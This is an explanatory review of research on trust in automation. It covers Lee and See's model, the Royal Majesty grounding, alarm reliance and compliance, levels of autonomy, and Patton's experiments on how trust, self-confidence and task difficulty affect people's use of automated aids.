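# Trust and the effective use of automation, from control rooms to autonomous AI

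## What trust, reliance and automation mean in this research

Researchers who study trust in automation want to know why people use some machines and refuse others, and whether they choose well. Their work belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology. *Trust in automation* (2004), a long review by Lee and See, defines automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Later work, including work on AI, still uses many of the review's terms. In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan had already argued that trust might affect how people deal with machines much as it affects how they deal with each other. Lee and See's version of the claim is that people mostly use the automation they trust and reject the automation they distrust.

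### Two ways to go wrong

Lee and See begin with failures of opposite kinds. One is the grounding of the Royal Majesty, a cruise ship that ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the evening of 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. According to its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The cable to the GPS antenna had come apart at the connector. Without satellite data, the receiver fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. The receiver chirped for about a second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm, and showed two short codes on a display three inches high. The autopilot's software did not detect the change and steered by the estimated positions.

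The officers had plenty of chances to catch the error. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the same GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the mistake. A separate radio navigation system showed the true position at the grounding site, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar when and where he expected one and took it for the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes; it probably marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy and told the master that he had, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The ship struck at 22:25, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.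 (Lee and See say the ship drifted for 24 hours. By the NTSB's times it was about 33 and a half.)

By contrast, some operators in the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. They had learned their trade by checking the pulp directly, but now they had to work from a screen. According to *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a critical review of the book, they were unsure what the symbols meant or what pressing a button did, and they turned to closed-circuit television to watch the floors they used to walk. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review in the Christian Science Monitor, reports that computers left some of these workers dependent on a machine they didn't trust, while others relied on the screen so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor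 unless it appeared on the screen.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for poor uses of automation. *Misuse* is overreliance, where people fail to monitor automation properly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation that would help, which they said false alarms commonly cause. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who still work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

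The Royal Majesty is the textbook case of misuse, though it doesn't fit the term perfectly. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance first among the probable causes, but it also cited the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he had seen and heard. The training and design failures are closer to abuse.

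### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See pair misuse and disuse, which are behaviors, with states of mind. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and it may lead to misuse. *Distrust* is trust that falls short of what the system can do, and it may lead to disuse. *Calibrated* trust matches the system's capabilities.

What exactly should trust match, though? A system's capabilities change from hour to hour and from one function to another. Lee and See therefore add that trust can be more or less *specific*. A person whose trust has high temporal specificity adjusts it as the system's capability fluctuates; with low temporal specificity, trust follows only the long-run record. The ship shows why this matters. Its GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and on most days of those years the officers' confidence in it was probably about right. On 9 June, an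 hour out of Bermuda, the same confidence became overtrust without anything happening in the officers' heads at all. (Even this much is inference. Nobody measured their trust. The NTSB worked back to it from testimony that suggested they thought the GPS better than the other instruments on the bridge.)

It helps to distinguish trustworthiness, trust and reliance, which people confuse in ordinary speech. *Trustworthiness* is how well the system will actually do its job, whatever anyone believes about it. Reliability, meaning how often the system is right, is a large part of it. Lee and See define *trust* as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. *Reliance*, which some studies call dependence, is the behaviour of using the system or acting on its output.

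Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each change while the other two stay the same. Take a driver who uses a navigation app. If the city closes a bridge overnight and the app's map doesn't show it, the app is less trustworthy, but a driver who hasn't heard about the closure trusts it as much as before and follows it to the barrier. If a friend complains that the app is hopeless, the driver may trust it less although it works as well as it did, but still follow it to an appointment in a strange town because there is no map in the car. If the driver takes the usual road to work and doesn't bother to switch the app on, only reliance has changed.

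A driver who trusts a navigation app may still not use it on the drive to work, which makes it hard to infer trust from behaviour. Lee and See note that people may not use a system they trust because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. Self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system, also affects the choice, so someone who knows every street in town may think highly of the app and never open it.

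### Attitude or intention

Not everyone uses the word *trust* for the attitude. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who wrote about trust inside organisations, defined it as a "willingness" to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Lee and See acknowledged that this was the most widely used definition but chose not to adopt it.

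Their reason comes from a framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A driver believes the app has live traffic data (a belief), feels that it will probably get them there on time (an attitude), means to follow it today (an intention) and follows it (behaviour). Lee and See place trust at the second step, attitude, while Mayer, Davis and Schoorman place it at the third, intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, compared the definitions and found that they conflict less than they appear to, since both groups hold that the attitude guides the intention. In their reconstruction, a person weighs how trustworthy the system seems against how risky it seems to manage without it, then decides whether to trust it.

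The choice of definition still changes what a study measures. A researcher who defines trust as an attitude will ask people about it, with a question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" One who defines it as an intention is likely to observe what people do and count use as trust. If an overworked operator switches on the automation only to reduce their workload, trust stays the same on the questionnaire but rises when measured by use. Lee and See warned that defining trust as an intention or a behaviour mixes up its effects with those of workload and self-confidence.

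A study that measures trust by use can't test whether trust leads to reliance, because its measures of trust and use are the same number. The attitude definition is therefore better for that question, even if the willingness definition is closer to what people mean when they say "I trusted him with my car keys".

Questionnaires also have faults. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that many of them mix questions about a person's overall attitude with questions about particular features, such as whether the person understands what the algorithm should do. People's answers also often conflict with their actions. Wisniewski and colleagues accept use as a measure of trust, but only if the researcher has controlled for outside influences such as workload.

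Wisniewski and colleagues also use their model to argue, against Lee and See, that appropriate reliance takes more than calibrated trust. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. They imagine a commuter whose old navigation system suggests a detour when staying on the motorway would most likely be better. The commuter judges the system's abilities accurately, so their trust is perfectly calibrated. But they have little confidence in their own sense of the traffic, overrate the risk of staying on the motorway, and wrongly take the detour. How much more than calibrated trust is needed is partly an empirical question.

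### When the alarm sounds and when it is silent

Research on alarms needs more specific terms, because people respond to an alarm in two ways. They get up and look for a fire when a smoke alarm sounds, and stay in bed when it is silent. Meyer called these responses compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define *compliance* as the tendency to do what the alert calls for. *Reliance*, in this narrower sense, is the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert.

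Simple arithmetic shows why someone might rely on an alarm's silence but not respond when it sounds. Suppose that fires break out on one night in a thousand, and that the alarm catches 99% of them but also goes off on 1% of the nights without a fire. Over a thousand nights there will be about one real alarm and ten false ones. So an alarm that is right 99% of the time is wrong about ten times out of eleven when it sounds, while its silence is almost never wrong. A household that sleeps soundly while the alarm is quiet and ignores it when it sounds has judged the odds correctly, though ignoring it may still be unwise given the harm a fire can do. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to designers setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

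In principle, then, false alarms should reduce compliance, and missed fires should reduce reliance. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance.

The Royal Majesty's officers were wrong to rely on the absence of alarms. The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same speed and compass readings, the two positions were practically identical and the alarm could not go off. The depth alarm was no help either, because it was still on its harbour setting of zero metres. At the usual three metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, according to the NTSB.

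### From a warning light to an AI agent

Automation ranges from simple warnings to systems that choose their own actions. A dashboard warning light signals one fact, such as low oil, and leaves every decision to the driver. An autopilot does more. The one on the Royal Majesty steered the ship for a day and a half along a track that people had programmed, and it corrected for wind and current as long as it had good position data. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps and chooses the steps itself. An agent asked to arrange a business trip may search for flights, compare hotels, find a clash in the calendar, rebook, and pay.

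*Autonomy* increases along this range. The term means how much a system decides and does without a person directing or approving each step. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a ten-level scale of autonomy in 2000, which MITRE, a US research organisation, reprints in a paper on automation in aviation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7, the computer acts first and then tells the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. MITRE adds that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving it engaged with the flight management computer for hours at a time. An AI agent may operate at several levels at once. The agent that arranges the trip, for example, might search without telling anybody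 but still need a person to click before it pays.

Reliance on an agent is therefore usually a matter of degree. The usual term is *delegation*, which means handing over a task or part of one. A person can delegate the search but make the booking themselves, or delegate both and check the receipts afterwards. Lee and See acknowledged that reliance on older automation is often a matter of degree too, and said they described it as engaging or disengaging a system mainly because this made misuse and disuse easier to discuss.

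### Reading a correlation

Much of the evidence on trust and reliance consists of correlation coefficients. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures follow a straight line. An *r* of 1 means that they rise together exactly, −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so when *r* is 0.5, one measure accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other.

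Muir and Moray (1996) reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. They also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. A correlation alone doesn't show whether operators use a system because they trust it or come to trust it because they have used it and it worked.

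## The argument that trust governs reliance

Lee and See think that trust and use affect each other, and they model this as a loop. The argument that trust governs reliance is older than their model, and its proponents haven't all claimed the same thing.

### From an analogy to a model

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, dealt with work in which a person sets the goals and monitors a computer that handles the moment-to-moment control. Trust matters in such work because the supervisor can't check everything the computer does. Lee and See describe the argument as the same analogy with trust between people that Sheridan had drawn in the 1970s. In 1988 Sheridan listed seven causes of trust in a machine, among them reliability, familiarity, usefulness and how easily people can understand it. He hoped that researchers could then define, measure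 and model trust. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, judged that they largely had.

The same review traces the experimental work to the doctoral research of Bonnie Muir, in Neville Moray's group at Toronto. Muir borrowed a theory about close relationships, in which trust begins with finding the other person predictable, moves on to thinking them dependable, and ends in faith. In 1987 she argued that low trust could keep operators from using automation, and that designers should aim for trust that fits the machine. She advised making the machine's workings easier to see, telling operators where its limits are, letting them decide how to divide the work with the machine, and correcting their particular misconceptions through training. In 1994 she added that distrust is hard to undo, especially after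 a trusted system fails, so managers should introduce new automation carefully.

Parasuraman and Riley made the more modest claim that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that use is hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ so much. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a review of research on self-driving vehicles, counts 14 interrelated factors in their model, some drawn from data and some hypothetical.

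By 2004 the studies seemed to contradict each other, and Lee and See set out to reconcile them. They again treated trust as central, and explained how it could matter a great deal without always showing in people's behaviour.

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also called *Trust in Automation*, examined the experiments that followed, covering 127 studies in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013. They concluded that trust varies in three layers. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a paper on power-grid control, summarises them. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Situational trust* depends on the current circumstances, such as how hard the task is. *Learned trust* is the person's evaluation of a system, based on past experience and the present interaction. A pilot might be wary of automation in general,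 trust this particular autopilot after 500 hours with it, and still trust it less in a storm.

Not all of the 127 studies tested whether trust leads to reliance. To qualify, a study had to have people use an automated system to achieve a goal, and to measure how trust, "or a trust-related behavior", related to another variable. An experiment on whether age affects trust would qualify, and so might one that treated use itself as the sign of trust. Hoff and Bashir still make a stronger claim than Lee and See did, writing that trust "often determines" people's willingness to rely on automation. But this willingness is close to what Mayer, Davis and Schoorman mean by trust, so part of the claim is nearly true by definition. Evidence is needed to show whether the willingness leads to use.

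### The steps from belief to use

Suppose an operator in a dairy can run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In Lee and See's model, she starts with beliefs about the controller, such as that it kept the flow steady last week, that it works poorly when the milk is very cold, and that the night shift thinks highly of it. She has seen some of this herself and heard the rest. She can't watch the controller calculate, so she relies largely on its display, which can mislead her. Lee and See cite a survey of over 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features like a street address and photographs of the organisation, which are weak evidence that the content is right.

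Her beliefs then shape her trust in one or more of three ways. She may estimate from the controller's record how often it will fail. She may trust it because other controllers from the same maker have worked well. Or she may just feel uneasy about it. Lee and See think that feeling matters most, and that it affects people's reasoning more than reasoning affects what they feel. Their evidence comes partly from neurology. In a gambling experiment, healthy people showed a bodily sign of emotion (a change in how well the skin conducts electricity) before they made risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did much worse at the task. This makes it plausible that feelings guide choices under uncertainty, but the experiment didn't involve automation, so applying its results to pumps is an inference.

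The operator's intention to use the controller depends on her trust in it, but also on how busy she is, how much trouble it is to engage, how much could go wrong, and how well she thinks she can run the pump herself. She might even intend to use a controller she distrusts, to find out how it behaves.

Finally, the intention becomes reliance if circumstances allow. If the flow surges and she has four seconds to act, but the controller takes ten seconds to set up, she will work by hand however much she trusts it. She may also set it up wrongly and not get the help she wanted.

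Lee and See therefore limit the claim, writing that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Their model allows for workload, so an overloaded operator who switches on a controller she distrusts is not a counterexample. But with enough other factors to appeal to, a defender of the model could explain away any mismatch between trust and use. It would still count against the model if researchers held workload, effort, risk and self-confidence equal and found that people used systems they distrusted as readily as those they trusted.

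### What trust rests on

Following Lee and Moray (1992), Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does, such as whether the controller keeps the flow steady. *Process* is how the automation works, including whether its method seems to the operator to suit the job. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

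These correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman saw as the grounds for trusting a person. The match is loosest for purpose, because a pump controller can't be benevolent. Lee and See reply that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway.

People can also reason from one kind of information to another. An operator who knows that the designers built the controller for milk may guess, without trying it, that it will do badly with cream. Lee and See expect trust to be steadier when it rests on several bases. If all the operator knows is that the controller has worked for a month, one bad day removes most of her reason to trust it. If she also understands how it works, she may see that a blocked filter caused the bad day and go on trusting it. Lee and See think this helps explain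 why trust in automation looks robust in some studies and fragile in others.

Muir had expected these bases to develop in order, as in her theory of close relationships, with faith coming last. When she and Moray tested this, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for had faith in it early and only later judged it dependable or predictable. Lee and See concluded that the bases are kinds of information, not stages, and that trust starts from whichever kind people get first. That fits the result, but it means the theory now predicts an order only if one knows what the operators have seen and read.

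Even well-informed trust can be too coarse. Lee and See use the term *resolution* for how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If four controllers work properly 60%, 70%, 80% and 95% of the time, an operator with poor resolution might trust all of them at about 75 on a scale of 100. That is nearly right on average, but she overtrusts the worst controller and distrusts the best. An operator with good resolution would trust the four to clearly different degrees.

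Trust varies in how specific it is to a function, as well as to a moment in time. An operator whose trust has high *functional specificity* might trust a controller in normal running but not during start-up. In experiments that Lee and See cite, a fault in one controller did not lower trust in others that worked independently. But Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spread to another within the same component. The operators evidently distinguished between separate machines more easily than between the functions of one machine.

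### The feedback loop

When the operator relies on the controller, she sees what it does and updates her beliefs about it. If she doesn't, she may learn nothing. How much she misses depends on what the automation does. Someone who ignores the advice of an aid that highlights possible targets on a screen can still see what it highlights, but an operator running a pump by hand can't see how well the controller would run it. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment when the automation became reliable again. It also provides a mechanism for Muir's warning about distrust.

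The loop can drive two similar people to opposite extremes. Take two operators, Ruth and Owen, with the same pump and the same controller. (The numbers are invented.) On a scale of 100, the controller deserves a trust of 90. Both put their own skill at 60, and each uses the controller whenever they trust it more than themselves. Ruth starts with a trust of 62 and Owen with 58. Suppose that each shift with the controller closes a tenth of the gap between a person's trust and what the controller deserves:

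new trust = old trust + 0.1 × (90 − old trust)

This is a simple version of the equation that Lee and Moray's time-series analysis suggested, in which trust changes quickly at first and then more slowly. Ruth uses the controller on the first shift, and her trust rises to 64.8. It reaches about 80 after ten shifts and about 87 after twenty. Owen works by hand, so he sees nothing that would change his trust, and it stays at 58. Lee and See think that in practice it might even fall. The gap between the two operators has grown from four points to almost thirty, and Ruth always uses automatic control while Owen always uses manual.

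Measuring the two of them after the twentieth shift would show that trust and use go together perfectly, even though most of the gap in trust would be a result of use. Only the small initial difference in trust would have caused a difference in use.

The loop also corrects too much trust better than too little. If the controller deserves a trust of only 40, Ruth's trust drops to 59.8 after one shift and she goes back to working by hand. Owen trusts the good controller too little to use it, so he never learns that he is wrong. But one compulsory shift with it would raise his trust to 61.2, enough for him to keep using it and come to trust it more, as Ruth does. This is a good reason to take care over people's first experience of a new system.

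Heavy overtrust takes longer to correct. An operator who started at 95 with the bad controller would need ten shifts to give it up, even if she noticed every fault. She probably wouldn't notice them all, since Muir and Moray found that operators monitor automation less when they trust it more. Lee and See point out that trust may then keep growing despite occasional faults.

Lee and See suggest that the loop could explain why researchers had seen large differences between individuals and a tendency to settle on fully automatic or fully manual control. Lasting differences in skill or temperament might also explain both. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), a study of automated driving, still starts from a loop in which drivers' trust depends on how well they think the automation performs, and in turn influences how they rely on it.

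### When trust should matter most

People don't need much trust where they can check. Someone who can see the level in a tank and knows that the valve shuts at the full mark can predict what the valve will do. With a complicated controller in changing conditions, nobody has time to work out everything it might do, and no procedure covers every case. Lee and See argue that trust then substitutes for full understanding. It replaces supervision when people can't observe directly, and it lets them choose without comparing every option.

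This is why they expect trust to influence reliance most when automation is complex and imperfect and the person has to adapt to things nobody planned for. Their support comes mostly from research on organisations, where trust tends to matter less in stable hierarchies that run on fixed procedures. Extending this to machines is reasonable, but it is a prediction. A good test would vary how well people can understand a system and measure whether that changes how strongly trust predicts use.

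Lee and See note that Moray and colleagues proposed giving the automation final authority when a decision is too urgent for a person to engage the automation in time.

Hoff and Bashir agree that the strength of the link between trust and reliance can vary with environmental conditions. One is workload. Biros and colleagues suggested in 2004 that people with a heavier workload may use a system even if they don't trust it. Another is whether company rules or regulations make people use a system. If they do, use is weak evidence of trust, although some operators find ways to disable a device they distrust.

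### The evidence for each claim

The general argument depends on several narrower claims, and the support for them varies.

**Trust can be measured.** Lee and See cite Zuboff's observations of workers in computerised plants and a series of laboratory studies, including those by Muir, by Lee and Moray, and by Lewandowsky and colleagues. Lee and Moray asked people about performance, process and purpose separately, and found that they didn't give the same vague answer to every question. The performance ratings followed the system's output most closely, while the process ratings responded most to whether there was a fault. In a later study, they found that trust and self-confidence were distinct.

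The evidence is weaker for trust as a lasting trait, which Hoff and Bashir call dispositional trust. Scores on Rotter's questionnaire about trust in other people are fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between tests taken seven months apart. For automation, researchers have used a "complacency" scale, meant to measure a general tendency to trust machines too readily. In one condition of an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, high scorers detected 53.4% of the automation's failures and low scorers only 18.7%, although one would expect complacent people to miss more. Lee and See speculate that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but it is equally possible that the scale measures something else.

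**People use the automation they trust.** Lee and See draw on their widest range of studies for this claim: simulated process plants, navigation systems in cars, aids for spotting targets, machining, and remote control of a robot. Most of the research used *microworlds*, simplified versions of real systems that keep only the essentials so that experimenters can control what happens. In the process-control studies, experimenters typically introduced faults and recorded how much operators said they trusted the automation and how much they used it. Trust and use tended to fall together.

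The theory predicts this, but there is another explanation. The experimenters changed the machine, so operators may have responded directly to its failures, and their trust ratings may have only reflected the same bad experience. Ruling this out requires changing what people think of a system without changing the system itself. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller came close to doing this in 1995. False alarms tend to make people respond more slowly to warnings, and the researchers counteracted this with gossip that understated how often the alarms were false. The alarms had not improved, so the change must have come from what people believed about them. It is harder to say whether those beliefs affected responses through trust, as an attitude distinct from belief.

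Some results fit this argument less well. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. If stated preference reflects trust, these people relied less on the source they trusted more. But Lewandowsky and colleagues found that trust was more closely tied to delegation when people thought they were delegating to a machine than to a colleague. So trust may matter more with machines than the original analogy with people suggests.

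**Trust follows reliability.** This claim has the most experiments behind it, since faults are easy to produce in a simulator. Lee and See report that trust falls when automation fails and recovers gradually if the fault was temporary. The relation is nonlinear, and some evidence suggests that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below a certain level. Estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, so it probably depends on the system and the task. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant error, presumably because people can learn to work around a consistent error. Riley found that people rely even on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

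Trust also responds more to bad experiences than to good ones. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), the trust of 75 participants moved more after a failure than after a success. Early experience counts heavily too. If a system starts badly and improves, people trust and use it less than its later record deserves. However, *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) cites studies to show that an automated aid can become more or less accurate without a corresponding change in how much people trust or depend on it. This loose link helps the argument about reliance, because if trust followed reliability perfectly, a designer could ignore trust and just build better machines. It also creates a difficulty, because the looser the link, the less a designer can count on a better machine to win people over.

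**Trust matters outside the laboratory.** Lee and See cite field studies of autopilots, flight management systems, ships' navigation and process plants, and conclude that trust "is not an artifact of controlled laboratory studies". These studies give good reason to think that trust is a real concern in workplaces. They are weaker evidence of how much trust changes what people do, because workload, training and company rules also vary and researchers cannot hold them constant.

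Air traffic control gives some reason to doubt that trust governs reliance. The EUROCONTROL review, *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, found that most research on trust had used simulated industrial processes, with little on air traffic. It also found some evidence that controllers ask whether a tool works and don't think in terms of trusting it at all. Its example is an alert for possible conflicts between aircraft, which came into service in the UK in 1996 after extensive trials. Reports on the alert discussed nuisance alerts, effectiveness and training, but none used the word "trust". Controllers knew that such alerts had reliability problems but came to rely on them anyway. The review's explanation is that people will trust automation if they understand its limits and can see its benefits. That is compatible with Lee and See's model, but a sceptic could say that understanding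 the limits and seeing the benefits are enough to explain the reliance, without mentioning trust.

*Understanding Is Key* (2018) studied UK railway signallers who use a system that sets train routes automatically. Their overall trust in it was neutral, and most thought it less competent than themselves. They all agreed that it works well when trains are running normally, and disagreed strongly that it works well during disruption. Yet they did not switch it off altogether. The study suggests that signallers may work out when they can trust the system and take over or restrict it the rest of the time. If so, their use does follow their trust, but a single question about overall trust would not show this. It also means that signallers get the least help from the automation when they are busiest.

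## The view that trust is one influence among several

Lee and See included workload, effort and self-confidence in their model but kept trust at the centre. Some researchers accept that these factors matter but doubt that trust should be central. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, objects that many researchers treat trust and reliance as so similar that they use one to measure the other. Yet Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, describe the average correlation between the two as "quite low". Patton concludes that the field may have given trust too much attention if the aim is to predict whether people will use a system.

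Everyone in this dispute accepts that trust has some effect, but the size of that effect compared with other influences matters in practice. A manager whose operators ignore a good automatic controller needs to know whether to improve their opinion of it or to give them more time, a simpler switch, or less to do.

### What else makes people use a machine

**Self-confidence** matters because operators weigh it against their trust in the automation. If two operators both rate a controller at 70 out of 100, the one who rates herself at 50 has a reason to hand over the job, and the one who rates himself at 90 has a reason to keep it. Their equal trust can't explain why only one of them uses the controller. Self-confidence can have this effect even when it is inaccurate. Patton cites research showing that people often overestimate their abilities, especially on difficult tasks. In a study by Horrey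 and colleagues (2009), drivers rated driving with a second task as no harder than driving without one, though they did significantly worse. People may therefore turn down help on the tasks where they most need it.

**Workload**, by one definition Patton gives, is the ratio of the mental resources a task needs to those a person has available. An operator with resources to spare can check a machine's advice or do the job by hand. Near her limit, she has to drop something, and checking is often the easiest thing to drop, so she relies on the machine more, whatever she thinks of it. Most of the studies Patton reviews found that people depend more on automation when the work is harder. A few found the opposite, possibly because choosing and setting up automation is also work.

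That is where the **effort of switching a system on** comes in. When people can choose between several levels of automation, they tend to pick one and stay with it. In an experiment by Harris and colleagues (1995), people who had trained for seven hours changed levels more often than newcomers did, and Patton thinks this was partly because switching took them less thought. If so, their trust need not have changed at all. (Seven hours with a system could easily change one's trust in it too, so the experiment doesn't separate the two very well.)

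**Lack of time** can stop people from using a system they trust, for example when a controller takes too long to set up. It can also lead them to use a system they don't trust. Someone with three seconds to accept or reject a recommendation can't check it, and may follow it only because the alternative is to guess.

**Lack of a real alternative** weakens the link between trust and use most directly. Suppose a dispatcher has eight loading bays to watch and an alert that tells her when a truck is full. She doesn't trust the alert because she has seen it miss full trucks and flag half-empty ones. But she can't watch all eight bays at once, so she sends off the trucks it flags and looks at the others when she can. Anyone who counted only how often she acted on the alert would think she was satisfied with it. Patton points out that this forced dependence is stressful and that the extra checking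 takes attention away from other work, effects that use alone doesn't reveal.

The opposite case appeared in one of Patton's experiments, where some people said they trusted an aid highly and had little confidence in themselves, but never switched it on. Patton doesn't explain why. The aid was off by default and they had to turn it on again for every trial, so the effort may have been part of the reason. Perhaps some just wanted to do the task themselves. People can also have motives unrelated to the machine's ability or their own, as in Patton's example of a driver who turns on self-driving to eat breakfast on the way to work.

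Lee and See could accept all of these cases, and they predicted several. Researchers have to measure several causes in the same people to find out how much each contributes.

### Patton's three experiments

Lee and Moray's work in the 1990s suggested that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Surprisingly, that work and a few similar studies also suggested that task difficulty does not affect whether people switch automation on. Several of the early studies were small or changed many things at once. Patton later ran three experiments with aids that people could turn on or off. In each one, participants did the task both by hand and with the aid, then chose whether to use the aid.

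The first used a simulated warehouse and 155 undergraduates, five of whom Patton left out of the analysis. On one half of the screen, a truck slowly filled with packages, and the student had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. The aid, which helped only with this task, put the word "DISPATCH" over the truck in large red letters and was right on 13 of 15 trials. On the other half, the student matched four-letter package codes. Patton made this task harder by using codes that looked alike.

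The harder codes reduced correct matches from 93% to 81% and trucks dispatched on time from 63% to 57%. But the students chose the aid about as often in the easy version as in the hard one (60% and 55%, too close to tell apart). Their confidence in their own dispatching also hardly changed, so they seem not to have noticed that they were dispatching less well.

Users did differ from non-users in how they rated the aid and themselves. Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than those who chose it once or twice, but those who chose it twice trusted it no more than those who chose it once. Self-confidence was highest among students who never chose the aid, lower among those who chose it once, and lowest among those who chose it twice. The gap between self-confidence and trust followed the same pattern, and Patton calls this gap "a driving force" behind the choice.

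That claim is stronger than the design allows. Patton sensibly asked for the ratings after the students had made their choice and worked through the block, to avoid putting the idea of trust in their heads beforehand. But by then the students who had chosen the aid had just seen more of it, and the others had just practiced more without it, so the choice may have shaped the ratings. The second and third experiments have the same weakness.

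The order of practice also affected how often students chose the aid. Those who first did the task by hand chose it more often than those who started with the aid, although trust minus self-confidence was practically the same in both groups. Something other than this difference therefore influenced their choice. Patton suggests that working by hand first made the benefit of the aid more obvious.

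In the second experiment, Patton made the automated task harder. Fifty-one people recruited online steered a ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its movements, and the participant had to identify the hostile ship and what it was doing. A machine-learning aid highlighted suspicious ships in yellow or red. It raised accuracy from 26% to 43%, and participants could choose whether to use it on each of the last eight trials.

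Participants used the aid on 52% of the trials with five ships and on 63% of those with twenty. This is weak evidence that difficulty matters, because Patton compared these two extremes after a test across all four levels had found no reliable difference. The aid picked out the right ship 89% of the time among five ships and 62% of the time among twenty, so people used it more, if anything, when it was less accurate. They may have been right to, since they also did much worse without it when there were twenty ships.

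People's use of the aid correlated at 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence and at 0.25 with trust alone. Neither correlation was statistically significant in this small sample. How well people did by hand was almost uncorrelated with how much they used the aid (0.007).

The third experiment kept the ships and widened the range of difficulty. Ninety people took part online, and Patton analysed data from 86 of them. Patton tried to change how hard 15 ships seemed by showing some people 2 ships first and others 28, but both groups found 15 ships about equally hard. The differences between 2, 15 and 28 ships were more informative.

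| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Difficulty as participants rated it, out of 5 | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Trials on which people chose the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the aid rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships and then levelled off, as did the gap between trust and self-confidence. The gap grew almost entirely because self-confidence dropped, while average trust in the aid barely changed. Making a neighbouring task harder had no effect on use. The experiments suggest that a change in a task's difficulty affects whether people use the aid when the aid helps with that task and the change is large enough for them to notice.

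Across all the trials in the third experiment, trust correlated with use at only 0.12, self-confidence at −0.28, and the difference between them at 0.32. Self-confidence alone therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in use, and adding trust raises this to about 10%. Patton also ran a regression, which estimates what each factor adds when the others stay the same. Trust predicted use until Patton included the number of ships. After that, self-confidence and the number of ships both predicted use, but trust did not.

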